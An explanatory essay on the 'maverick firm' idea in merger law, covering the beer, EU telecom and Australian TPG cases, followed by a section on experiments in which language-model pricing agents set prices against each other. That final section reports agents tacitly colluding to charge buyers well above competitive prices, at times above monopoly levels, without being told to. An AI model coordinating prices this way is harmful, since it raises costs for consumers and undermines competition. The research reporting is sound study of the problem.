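Suppose firm C in the four-firm example is about to run out of money. If it shuts down and nobody takes over its plant, the others can raise the price from $30 to $50. Selling C to B has the same result, only sooner, so blocking the sale saves buyers $1,200 in each period that C survives and nothing after that. But if a company with no other sales in the market would take over C's plant, the price could stay at $30 indefinitely. An authority should therefore ask who else would buy the firm or its assets, and what existing sales that buyer would want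 to protect from a low price.

Distress also changes how a firm sets prices. A company desperate for cash cares less about next year's profits, so it will undercut prices it used to keep to. A failing firm may therefore look like an unusually strong maverick shortly before it disappears. This is a reason to be careful with evidence of recent price cuts by both Sprint and Spirit.

In the coal case, Triton's weakness counted against the government in another way. Its debts and high costs kept its prices up, so there were no low prices for Judge Bates to protect. A firm in financial trouble is likely to be a maverick if the trouble makes it desperate to sell, but not if it leaves the firm unable to cut its prices.

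### Modelo and the price leader

The best-documented US example of a maverick never produced a contested ruling, because Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI) and the Justice Department settled. The January 2013 complaint, which Miller et al. quote at length, alleged that ABI, the largest brewer, announced price increases each year in late summer, to take effect in early fall, and made them easy to see so that its competitors would "get in line." It also alleged that MillerCoors had largely followed in most recent years.

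ABI's internal "Conduct Plan" supported the allegation. It called for simple, consistent and transparent price changes "so competitors can clearly see the plan," which let MillerCoors know what ABI wanted.

Modelo, the maker of Corona, had its own "Momentum Plan" to gain sales "by shrinking the price gaps" between Corona and cheaper beers such as Budweiser. Each time ABI and MillerCoors raised their prices and Modelo did not, the extra cost of switching to Corona fell. The Department argued that this increasingly limited ABI's ability to lead prices higher, and that the limit would disappear if ABI took full control of Modelo.

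Miller et al. tried to measure that limit. They also examined the 2008 joint venture that combined the US operations of Miller and Coors, which the Department had allowed because it expected savings in distribution to offset any loss of competition.

### Estimating who would cheat on the price of beer

An analyst can observe what a brewer earns by following ABI, but not what it would have earned by cheating. Miller et al. calculate the missing figures from supermarket sales of 13 brands in 37 regions and an earlier estimate of how drinkers switch between beers when prices change.

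In their model of price leadership, ABI and its followers each charge the price they would set independently plus a shared markup that ABI announces. Modelo and Heineken stay outside this group, so the economists can infer their costs directly from their prices and how their customers respond. For the group's members, the economists try out a value for the shared markup, subtract it from the actual prices, and infer costs from the remainder. They can then compute three profits for each member: K from following ABI, D from cheating and P from independent competition.

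ABI raises the markup until any further increase would make one of its followers cheat. For that follower, the two sides of the incentive constraint are equal. The constraint uses η in place of the discount factor because η also reflects how long a brewer can cheat unnoticed and how long the punishment lasts. Miller et al. use the 2008 merger to choose the value of η. A higher η implies a larger markup and therefore lower estimated costs. They select 0.26, the value at which ABI's estimated costs changed after the merger by the same amount as the importers' costs.

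That would be an absurdly low discount factor, but it is less strange as a combined measure. If firms weight the next period at 0.9, expect the market to survive it with probability 0.9, and can cheat for two periods before suffering one period of punishment, η is 0.27.

The estimated markup was $1.20 per 12-pack in the 2007 fiscal year and $1.80 in 2010. Following ABI's lead raised the industry's profits by 17 percent before the merger and 22 percent after it, compared with independent competition. Drinkers' losses were about 1.6 times the brewers' gains before the merger and about 1.8 times after it.

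Before 2008, Coors, the smallest member of the group, was the follower on the point of cheating. In a simulation of 2010 without the merger, Coors makes $11.85 million by following, $12.77 million by cheating and $9.22 million in independent competition. Its threshold, (D − K)/(D − P), is 0.26, which equals the estimated value of η. Coors was therefore the maverick in American beer by Baker's definition, even though it matched ABI's increases and, like the hypothetical firm C, looked perfectly cooperative.

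Modelo had never joined ABI and MillerCoors in coordinating prices, so it limited the price from outside the group rather than by cheating. Its low prices drew customers away from both firms and made coordination less rewarding for them. An authority that looked only for a firm with a record of resisting price increases would have identified Modelo but not Coors.

### Why cost savings did not protect drinkers

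The simulations show what each merger does to prices per 12-pack, with and without lower production and shipping costs:

| Merger | Cost savings | Shared markup | ABI's prices | Miller and Coors | Modelo's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Coors | None | +$0.39 | +$0.55 | +$0.90 and +$1.28 | −$0.04 |
| Miller and Coors | As estimated | +$0.51 | +$0.50 | +$0.67 and +$0.52 | −$0.03 |
| ABI and Modelo | None | +$0.40 | +$0.59 | +$0.48 for both | +$3.39 |
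| ABI and Modelo | Large | +$0.32 | +$0.32 | +$0.32 for both | +$1.53 |

Miller and Coors achieved large savings, which Miller et al. put at $0.52 and $0.79 per 12-pack, not counting the savings from shorter shipping distances. With those savings, most prices would have stayed about the same if the brewers had competed independently after the merger, so the Department's prediction was right to that extent. But the merger also removed Coors as the follower closest to cheating. At the old markup, the combined firm's threshold is about 0.21 without the savings and 0.19 with them. Lower costs raised the value of following ABI more than they raised the gain from cheating, so the savings allowed the group to add a larger markup.

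The reason is different for ABI and Modelo. After 2008, MillerCoors was the follower closest to cheating, so the shared markup depended on its profits. When ABI raises the price of Corona, some of Corona's drinkers switch to MillerCoors, which now earns more by following. Its threshold falls from 0.26 to 0.21, and ABI can raise the markup until MillerCoors is again about to cheat. Savings at ABI and Modelo hardly affect this calculation because they do not change MillerCoors' costs. The markup rises by $0.32 even with the table's "large" savings, which are just big enough to cancel every price increase that independent competition would have produced.

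Merging firms often respond to an antitrust complaint by promising lower costs. In the beer simulations, cost savings offset the unilateral effects but leave most of the coordinated effects in place. Courts therefore have good reason to ask whose incentive constraint the savings would change.

The figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the brewers were coordinating both before and after 2008. The model cannot show that they were, and it cannot predict when a merger would start coordination in a market that had none. Industry histories that describe ABI as the price leader long before 2008 give the assumption some support. The second is that ABI's costs changed in line with the importers'. InBev also bought Anheuser-Busch in 2008, and the new management could have changed ABI's costs independently of the importers'. The raw prices are consistent with coordination after the merger.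 ABI's prices rose abruptly along with those of Miller and Coors, while import prices stayed on trend.

### Remedies that try to preserve a maverick

The agencies can allow a merger but require the companies to sell assets to a firm that will compete in the maverick's place. The buyer needs the means to disrupt the market and a reason to do so.

ABI first offered to sell Modelo's half of Crown, which imported Corona into the United States, to Constellation, a wine and liquor company that owned the other half. Constellation would have depended on ABI for its beer, which would have given ABI leverage over a rival. Under the settlement, Constellation instead received permanent rights to Modelo's brands in the United States and a brewery in Mexico to supply them, so it could expand without ABI's consent. It also had no Budweiser sales to protect, and so resembled the outside buyer in the four-firm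 example, under whom C continues to hold the price at $30. But Constellation could still decide that following ABI was more profitable than Modelo's old plan, and the settlement could not require it to keep Corona cheap.

The wireless settlement was more ambitious, because it was meant to create a carrier that did not yet exist. RCR Wireless News reported that Dish was to receive Sprint's prepaid businesses, some of its radio spectrum and access to cell sites. The plan helped the companies in court. In *Justice Department Welcomes Decision in New York v. Deutsche Telecom*, the Department noted that Marrero cited the benefits of its settlement when he refused to block the merger.

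Dish had the right incentive for a maverick because it had few wireless customers to lose, but it lacked the means. It had to build a national network while its customers relied on the networks of the carriers it was supposed to challenge. Crandall and Hazlett think the merger was good for consumers, but they conclude that creating Dish's network had no plausible competitive benefit. In August 2025, Dish's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell a large part of its spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to run its mobile service mainly on AT&T's network.

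The Department still worried about price leadership after the beer settlement. In 2020, when Constellation had been selling Corona for seven years, ABI bought the owner of the much smaller Kona brand, and the Department required the sale of Kona's business in Hawaii. Miller et al. note the Department's argument that ABI would find it easier to coordinate prices without Kona as an independent competitor.

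## How European and Australian cases have used the idea

European guidelines describe a maverick as a firm that disrupts coordination, but in most cases where the European Commission has found one, the Commission was mainly concerned with something else, usually unilateral effects. This is probably partly because a court defeat in 2002 made coordination harder to prove.

### What the Airtours judgment requires

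In 1999 the Commission prohibited the British tour operator Airtours from buying its rival First Choice. The deal would have left Airtours, Thomson and Thomas Cook as the three large sellers of package holidays in the UK. The Commission expected each of them to put fewer holidays on sale, which would keep prices up without any agreement.

Airtours challenged the Commission's decision to block its merger with First Choice and won. *Case T-342/99 Airtours v. Commission* notes that no European court had overturned a merger prohibition before. In *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance set the three conditions that the Commission's guidelines later adopted: firms must be able to monitor each other, have a reason not to cheat, and be safe from reactions by competitors or customers that would undo the result. According to Agence Europe's *Court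 annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (2002), the court held that the Commission's case met none of the three.

A disruptive firm can prevent any of these conditions from being met. If it can expand in secret, the other firms cannot tell whether it is cheating. In the earlier four-firm example, the second condition fails at any price above $30 because firm C earns more by cheating. The third would fail if C stayed outside the group and sold its 35 units just below the group's price.

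The judgment therefore allows for a maverick without relying on the term. Bromfield and Olczak (2018), in *The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions*, cite a finding that the term appeared in no European merger case in the 1990s.

The conditions don't fully fit the maverick argument, because they give a yes-or-no answer on whether firms can coordinate, while a maverick may only limit how far they can do so. In the four-firm example, the firms can coordinate at $30 before B buys C and at $50 afterwards. To show that this merger is harmful, the Commission would have to apply the conditions to a price, such as $40, that the firms could sustain only after the merger.

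### tele.ring and the move to unilateral effects

Until 2004 the Commission could block a merger only if it created or strengthened a dominant position, held by one firm or by several collectively. This test did not cover some mergers that could lead to higher prices without any coordination, even if the merged firm was still smaller than the market leader. For example, the second- and fourth-largest firms in a market might merge when many customers see them as each other's best substitute. A 2004 reform closed this gap by letting the Commission block any merger that would significantly impede effective competition.

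One of the first cases to test the new rule was T-Mobile Austria's proposed purchase of tele.ring, a small Austrian mobile operator with low prices. Luebking (2006), a European Commission official, notes in *T-Mobile Austria/tele.ring* that the merger would not have made T-Mobile the market leader. The Commission nevertheless expected serious harm, "mainly through unilateral effects." Part of its evidence was that, judged by gains in market share, tele.ring had been the only operator to play an active role in the market over three years.

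The Commission allowed the deal in April 2006 with conditions. According to the European Commission's *Commission clears acquisition of Austrian mobile phone operator tele.ring by T-Mobile*, T-Mobile promised to sell some of tele.ring's radio frequencies and antenna sites to operators with smaller market shares than its own. The Commission particularly had in mind H3G, owned by the Hong Kong group Hutchison. It argued that H3G would probably set low prices too, because it had similar incentives to tele.ring and its customers had similar calling habits.

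This forecast was based on H3G's incentives, since H3G had not yet played tele.ring's role. It was partly reasonable, because a network with few customers has little to lose from a low price. But the Commission expected H3G to matter more only after it had built a nationwide network and suitable phones had become common. Until then, Austrian customers might have had neither tele.ring nor a full replacement. H3G's incentives could also change as it grew, which may have happened with Southwest.

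The Commission also could not rule out coordinated effects, and it mentioned tele.ring's role again in discussing them. It did not have to decide the point because T-Mobile's commitments had settled the case.

Charles River Associates, an economics consultancy, objected to the Commission's reasoning. It argued that any analysis of unilateral effects has to take account of a firm with low costs and low prices, so "the word 'maverick' adds nothing to the analysis." Bromfield and Olczak accept this when the maverick is outside the merger, but they think the label may be useful when the maverick is one of the merging firms.

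Their reason is that economists who simulate mergers usually assume the merged firm will keep selling both products and change only the prices. Suppose an independent operator charges €15 a month, and its new owner charges €25 for its own plan. A simulation might predict the €15 plan will go up to €17. If the new owner instead closes the plan and moves everyone to the €25 one, each customer pays €10 more, five times the predicted increase. The Commission assumed tele.ring would disappear from the market in this way. Calling a firm a maverick can draw attention to this possibility, but the Commission still needs evidence that the new owner would close the cheap plan.

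### How often the Commission has found a maverick

Bromfield and Olczak searched the Commission's merger decisions from 2000 to 2013. They left out more than 90 percent of about 4,000 cases, which the Commission had cleared quickly and without conditions, and a few that had no English text. That left the 274 decisions mentioned earlier. The Commission considered whether some firm was a maverick in 22 of them and concluded that one was in only five:

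| Case | Maverick | The Commission's concern |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile Austria/tele.ring (2006) | tele.ring, a mobile operator | Mainly unilateral effects, with coordinated effects also possible |
| Linde/BOC (2006) | Linde, a gas supplier | Coordinated effects |
| StatoilHydro/ConocoPhillips (2008) | JET, a chain of Swedish gas stations | Unilateral effects |
| Oracle/Sun Microsystems (2010) | Sun's database subsidiary | Unilateral effects |
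| T-Mobile/Orange (2010) | Three, a UK mobile operator outside the merger | Three losing access to a shared network |

Linde/BOC is the only case in which the Commission used the maverick concept purely as its guidelines describe it. Linde had less than 5 percent of the relevant market. Another supplier also competed aggressively, but the Commission doubted that it could expand. Linde had both the means and the incentive to expand, which is what distinguishes a maverick from a fringe firm.

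The maverick label mattered less in the Swedish case. The Commission argued only that JET would no longer be an independent competitor, which is true of the target in any merger. In the Oracle case, the Commission feared that Oracle would downgrade Sun's database product. Oracle replied that the Commission had shown neither that the product was a maverick nor that it competed closely with Oracle's own. The Commission answered that closeness of competition was only one of the relevant factors.

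In T-Mobile/Orange, the maverick, Three, was outside the merger but shared network capacity with the merging companies. The Commission worried that they would end the arrangement or let its quality decline. A maverick outside a merger is usually reassuring because it can go on disrupting the market, but an authority that counts on one should check whether the merging firms control something the maverick needs.

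In all four cases where the Commission found that a merging firm was a maverick, the companies had to offer remedies in the market concerned. In nine others, the Commission considered whether a merging firm was a maverick but did not establish it, and it intervened in only two. This doesn't show that finding a maverick changes the outcome, because the Commission may look harder for one when it already has other reasons to intervene. None of its 12 prohibitions in the sample applied the concept.

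Counts based on searches for "maverick" also miss decisions in which the Commission made much the same point in other terms. By 2016, it was relying on one of those terms in a major case.

### Hutchison's attempt to buy O2

The Commission treated Three as a maverick worth protecting in 2010, but later had to assess a merger involving Three itself, when its owner, Hutchison, tried to buy the rival operator O2. According to Clifford Chance's *The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms Judgment* (2023), O2 was the second-largest of the four UK network operators and Three the smallest. Together they would have had more than 40 percent of the market.

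The Commission blocked the deal in May 2016. *The General Court annuls the Commission's decision to block the proposed acquisition* (General Court of the European Union, 2020) summarizes the Commission's concern that the merged company would face only two other network operators. The Commission argued, among other things, that Three was an "important competitive force," a term its 2004 guidelines use in discussing unilateral effects. It did not claim that the merged company would be dominant.

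Hutchison challenged the decision, and the General Court annulled it in May 2020. The same court had decided *Airtours* under an earlier name. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *General Court strikes blow to EU Commission in mobile telecoms merger* (2020) called the ruling the equivalent of *Airtours* for mergers that cause unilateral harm without creating a dominant firm.

The General Court held that an important competitive force has to stand out from its competitors. It must compete particularly aggressively on price and force the others to match it. The judges reasoned that without this requirement, any firm that exerted some pressure in a market with few sellers would qualify. Hutchison's company argued that the Commission could then oppose almost every merger between competitors.

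The Commission appealed, and in July 2023 the EU's highest court set the ruling aside. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court must rule once more on the lawfulness* (2023) explains that a firm qualifies if it matters more to competition than one would expect from its market share or similar measures. The full judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour* (2023), adds that price is often not the only factor, since quality and innovation may matter just as much. Several firms in the same market can qualify.

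The Court of Justice also rejected the General Court's requirements that the Commission meet a standard of proof stricter than "more likely than not" and show that Three and O2 were "particularly close" competitors.

### An important competitive force compared with a maverick

Unlike a maverick, an important competitive force can matter even if all its rivals are already competing as hard as they can, because a merger would end the competition between it and the firm it merges with.

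Market share gives a rough first estimate of where customers go when they leave a company. Suppose a carrier with 20 percent of the market wants to buy one with 10 percent. If departing customers chose among the remaining carriers in proportion to market share, one in eight would go to the small carrier. If each of them brought in €20 of profit a month, the merged company would recover an average of €2.50 a month for every customer who left the larger brand. If the small carrier instead attracts 30 percent of those customers, the merged company recovers €6, so it has much more reason to raise prices than market shares suggest.

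The General Court was right to worry that a loose test might cover every firm. One way to measure a firm's influence, though the Court of Justice did not prescribe it, is to compare its share of new customers with its market share. Both sets of shares add up to 100 percent, so not every firm can have a larger share of new customers than of the market, but most can. If four carriers have 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent of existing subscribers and win 25, 30, 25 and 20 percent of new ones, all except the largest qualify.

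The finding does not settle a case by itself. The Court of Justice treated it as one factor among several, and held that the General Court had misread the Commission's decision as making the finding sufficient. The Commission must still show that the merger as a whole would significantly impede competition. It can use evidence of how often customers switch between the two merging companies, what profits those companies earn and how well the remaining competitors could respond.

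To prove harm from the loss of a maverick, the Commission must show that the *Airtours* conditions would hold once the maverick was gone, not just that customers like its prices.

Firm C in the four-firm example would probably meet both definitions, since it holds the market price at $30 with only a tenth of the sales. Coors, which looked cooperative before 2008, is harder to classify because it limited the markup that Anheuser-Busch InBev could lead, but an authority looking for an unusually strong competitor would have had little reason to pick it. Conversely, a carrier with an excellent new network could be an important competitive force in a market where no firms were coordinating.

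The 2023 ruling makes it easier for the Commission to protect a small, aggressive firm without alleging coordination. The Commission may therefore have less need for the maverick argument, except where the merging firms don't compete closely with each other but one of them still limits coordination in the market.

No court has finally decided whether Three qualified. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, which in June 2026 was still hearing arguments about whether it needed to rule at all (Crofts, 2026, *EU court explores need to rule on abandoned O2-Three merger in UK*). Hutchison said that future telecom mergers in the EU depended on the answer. The Commission replied that the deal was dead and that the UK had left the EU. Three has merged with Vodafone's UK business, which reduced the number of network operators from four to three anyway.

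### Whether TPG would have entered the Australian mobile market

In the European cases, the firm was already competing in the market, whereas an Australian court had to decide whether a firm with a disruptive reputation would have built a mobile network.

TPG was Australia's second-largest provider of fixed broadband, with about 25 percent of the market in 2018. Only Telstra, Optus and Vodafone ran national mobile networks. TPG had started to build a fourth in 2017 but later stopped. In August 2018 it agreed to merge with Vodafone.

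The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) opposed the merger in May 2019. It argued that there was a real chance TPG would resume building its network if it stayed independent. TPG would then offer low prices to win customers, Vodafone would have to respond, and Telstra and Optus would respond to Vodafone. On this argument, the merger would remove a future competitor, which would be harmful whether or not the three existing operators coordinated.

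The legal test and the burden of proof both favoured the ACCC. In Australian merger law, a reduction in competition is "likely" if there is a real chance of one, even if it is not more probable than not. Vodafone had asked the Federal Court to declare the merger lawful, so it had to disprove that chance and would lose if the judge was left uncertain.

The lower threshold can matter a great deal when the maverick has not yet entered the market. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a company will enter and save customers $400 million. A merger that rules out its entry costs customers $100 million on average. A court that asks only whether entry is more likely than not would count this as no loss.

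The ACCC still lost in *Vodafone Hutchison Australia Pty Limited v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), where Justice John Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia found it "extremely unlikely" that TPG would build a mobile network in the next five years. His reasoning relied heavily on David Teoh, who ran TPG and whose vote the project needed. Middleton thought Teoh came across as a market disruptor with an unconventional style, but "obviously not foolhardy." Teoh had wanted to enter in 2017 but no longer did.

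Middleton also considered whether TPG could pay to build its own network and get access to a competitor's network in the meantime. He accepted that some of the ACCC's suggestions for overcoming these obstacles might work, but pointed out that TPG's shareholders, not the ACCC, would bear the risk.

His distinction between having a disruptive reputation and having a reason to enter is sound. TPG's record in broadband was weak evidence of what it would do in mobile, where it faced different costs and stronger rivals. An incentive test also depends on whether building a network would have been profitable.

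Middleton's reliance on testimony is more debatable. The ACCC argued that executives who want a merger are poor witnesses about what they would do without it. In March 2019, seven months after agreeing to the merger, TPG's board formally decided that a mobile network was not feasible. Middleton knew that the witnesses had an interest in the outcome, but nobody had challenged their honesty and other evidence supported their testimony.

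He added that TPG had revealed its plans and limitations to its competitors during the trial, which would make it even harder for TPG to return to the mobile market. He denied that this made the court process self-fulfilling. But other merging companies could similarly help their case by testifying publicly that they have no plans to compete. Plans and budgets from before the merger talks are better evidence, although they can go out of date.

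Middleton also thought that TPG would have been a weak competitor even if it had tried again. Under Australian law, a brief period of competition is not enough, so the ACCC's case depended on TPG surviving as well as entering. He expected the merged company to be a stronger rival to Telstra and Optus than Vodafone could be alone. The judge in the T-Mobile and Sprint case had made a similar prediction two days earlier.

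The ACCC did not appeal, because it would have had to show that Middleton had made an error of law. Its chairman, Rod Sims, said that "competition is lost when incumbents acquire innovative new competitors." But the ACCC had not convinced Middleton that TPG would have become such a competitor in mobile service.

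## What happens when unlike AI agents set prices against each other

Competition authorities treat pricing algorithms as aids to coordination, and the best-known experiment with language models supports this view. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two simulated firms. In each period, each copy received its firm's cost, recent prices, its own earlier notes and an instruction to maximize long-run profit, and then chose a price. The copies could not communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they soon charged more than two competing firms would.

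Both sellers in that market ran on the same model. Real competitors may buy software from different suppliers, give it different instructions or set prices by hand. Some field evidence suggests that these differences matter. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German gas stations. In markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

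An AI agent that differs from the others in the market it joins may act as a maverick or only as a fringe firm. It may also prevent coordination by changing its price erratically. If it loses money that way, its owner has good reason to replace it.

### Differences in patience and data

The incentive constraint implies that a seller is more likely to cheat if it is impatient or if its rivals cannot see its prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a freely available language model. Two agents sold a product that cost $1 a unit to make. Competing sellers would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist about $1.92. The agents could see up to 100 past rounds but did not know the demand formula. A game ended when the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive rounds, or after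 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues ran ten games for each pairing.

Each agent's prompt set its discount factor at either 0.95 (patient) or zero (impatient). Two patient agents settled at $1.80 on average, 22 percent above the competitive price, and two impatient agents settled at the competitive price. A patient agent and an impatient one settled at $1.62, 10 percent above the competitive price. The mixed pair's price was about a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, while the patient pair's was almost three quarters of the way.

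The impatient agent is the clearest maverick in these experiments. Its instructions gave it more reason to undercut, and its presence led the patient agent to charge less. The patient agent charged $1.80 against another patient agent, but in a typical game against the impatient one, it settled at about $1.65 and the impatient agent settled at $1.60. At those prices, the impatient agent earns about 13 percent more per round than its rival.

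In theory the effect should have been larger. An agent with a discount factor of zero ignores any future price war, so it should choose the price that earns the most in the current round. Against a rival at $1.65, that price is about $1.55. But charging $1.60 instead reduces the agent's profit by less than 1 percent, and an agent that has to learn from its own sales could easily miss the difference.

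Keppo and colleagues also extend the incentive constraint to sellers with unequal data. Let ρ be the probability that a seller's rival notices when the seller cheats. In the notation used earlier, the seller keeps to the terms if

δ ≥ (D − K)/(D − K + ρ(K − P)).

The large supplier in the first example of this constraint had a threshold of 0.57. If its rivals noticed cheating only half the time, the threshold would rise to 0.73, and the supplier, with a δ of 0.7, would cheat. The well-informed seller therefore has more reason to cheat, because its rival cannot see what it does.

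In the experiment, one agent saw both sellers' past prices and the other saw only its own. The average price fell to $1.58, 7 percent above the competitive level. In a typical game, the poorly informed agent charged $1.60 from early on. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55.

The well-informed agent undercut its rival, as the theory predicts, but it is hard to call it a maverick. The rival never joined in raising the price, so there was no coordination to disrupt. The remaining 7 percent may not reflect weak coordination either. A seller whose rival charges $1.55 would earn the most by charging about $1.51, and the poorly informed agent may have stayed at $1.60 because it could not see its rival's price.

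Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini, a newer commercial model, in five games per pairing. The percentages compare each average price with the competitive price:

| Pair | DeepSeek agents | GPT-5-mini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| Unequal data | $1.58 (+7%) | $2.09 (+42%) |
| Both impatient | $1.47 (0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |

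Differences between the agents lowered the price again, but not by enough to help buyers much. Both GPT-5-mini pairs with unlike agents charged more than the monopoly price of $1.92. The impatient GPT-5-mini pair made the opposite mistake and charged only a few cents above cost, whereas a seller that cares only about this round's profit would charge $1.47. An impatient agent may therefore be a maverick in that it lowers the group's price, but the resulting price depends heavily on the model.

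### Differences in size and method

In one experiment, a weaker model that might have disrupted a stronger one by misunderstanding it delayed high prices but did not prevent them. Keppo and colleagues paired their DeepSeek agent, which has about 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with a version less than half that size. The two agents, both patient, settled at $1.78, which is 21 percent above the competitive price and almost the same as the price two large agents reached. They took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two large agents.

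Keppo and colleagues describe the larger agent as a leader and the smaller one as its follower. In a typical game, the larger agent kept its price fairly steady around $1.82 while the smaller one tried different prices. Once the smaller agent had settled between $1.80 and $1.85, the larger one dropped its price to $1.75 and kept it there. When the larger agent charges $1.75 and the smaller one charges $1.80, the larger one earns about 15 percent more than its follower. The smaller agent did not retaliate, so the larger one could take extra sales without ending the coordination.

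A difference in method had a greater effect. A Q-learning agent is a much simpler program than a language model, and it learns by trial and error which price earns the most after each combination of recent prices. Keppo and colleagues first trained such agents against each other until their choices stopped changing, then paired one with a patient language-model agent. In ten games the Q-learning agent stuck to the rules it had learned, and in another ten it kept learning. None of the 20 games settled within 1,000 rounds.

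The final prices were 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8 percent above it when the agent was still learning. These figures use the lower of the two prices in the last round, so they probably make the pairs look more competitive than an average would. Even so, the prices in the second case, which never settled, were slightly further above the competitive level than the stable price of the agents with unequal data.

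Coordination failed because neither kind of agent responded to the other in a way that rewarded high prices, not because the Q-learning agent was a maverick by nature. Earlier experiments found that Q-learning agents can keep prices high among themselves, and two patient language-model agents did so here. When the two kinds were paired, the language-model agent held its price steady and described this in its written reasoning as a way to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning agent kept jumping between prices. The language-model agent then cut its own price to avoid losing sales. This instability might disappear if someone trained the two kinds of agent together.

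### Models from four companies in one market

Lee ran the broadest test of unlike language models. Four sellers competed in a market like the one Keppo and colleagues used. Each seller ran on the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as the provider allowed. Lee tried 11 combinations: all four sellers on the same model, two on each of two models, and one on each of the four. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run.

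With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. A seller earns about $0.08 per period at the first and $0.20 at the second. Lee measures coordination with the collusion index, which places average profit on a scale between these two levels:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means that the sellers earn no more than they would by competing, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopoly. The index is about −0.4 both when all four sellers charge $1.14, because they make little on each sale, and when they all charge $3.00, because most buyers have left. Lee therefore also reports prices and consumer surplus (what buyers gain beyond the price they pay). The consumer index in the table is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price. A run counts as settled if at most five of its last 50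 periods contain a price change.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 | Consumer index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
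| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce coordination. The index averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the unmixed ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

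#### Gemini as an anchor

Lee attributes much of the pattern to an anchor, a seller whose high price sets the level at which the others settle. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped reacting to rivals. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. The price reached by then tended to last.

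Markets with Gemini settled at higher prices. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had an index of 0.92, higher than a market with four Gemini sellers or one with four Claude sellers. A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.73, while the all-Gemini and all-DeepSeek markets averaged 0.48.

A seller can be an anchor only if it stops cutting while the price is still high, so a high opening price is not enough. DeepSeek sellers opened at $2.74 on average, above Claude, but four of them ended at $1.51. In the first 30 periods they changed their prices more than three quarters of the time and answered 63 percent of new undercuts with a cut.

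Agents can also settle on a price too soon. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, all the sellers stayed at $3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have made by competing. In their notes, the agents described this as stable cooperation. The price that would have maximized their combined profit was almost a third lower.

#### One model in two roles

DeepSeek behaved like a maverick with Claude but more like a fringe firm with Gemini. Four Claude sellers had an average price of $1.91 and an index of 0.79. With two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers, the average price was $1.56 and the index was 0.33. The DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Claude sellers and earned more.

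Against Gemini, DeepSeek also charged about six cents less and earned more, but profits stayed high. Buyers gained because the average price fell from $2.29 with four Gemini sellers to $1.82. But part of that drop only brought the price down to the monopoly level from above it, and the index hardly changed. The DeepSeek sellers mostly benefited from the high price that Gemini supported.

All the sellers in Lee's experiment had the same costs and nearly identical instructions, so DeepSeek had no more incentive than the others to undercut. It was therefore not a maverick under a definition based on incentives. The models differed in how they reacted to their rivals. Such a difference can lower prices just as a difference in costs can, but an analyst can rely on it less because a new version of the model might react differently.

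#### Who took the profit

Pairing the models two at a time produced a consistent ranking by earnings, with DeepSeek first, then Claude, then Gemini, and GPT well behind. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the index was 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers and 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. The Gemini sellers kept the price up, and the DeepSeek sellers took more of the sales. The theory of price leadership predicts this, because a leader that holds a high price loses customers to followers that charge slightly less.

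The ranking was slightly different when all four models shared a market. Claude came first with 0.16, followed by DeepSeek with 0.12, Gemini with 0.09 and GPT with −0.29. The top three scores were close together, and GPT's was well below them.

The ranking also shows that an authority could easily pick the wrong seller. The seller that profited most from high prices had undercut those prices, so an authority looking for either the biggest beneficiary of high prices or a discounter that protected buyers might pick the same one.

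#### Why markets with GPT did not settle

Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling even in markets with Gemini, whose prices had settled in 19 of 20 runs on its own. GPT kept moving its price slightly toward its rivals' prices and the other sellers responded, so prices kept changing. GPT's notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the others.

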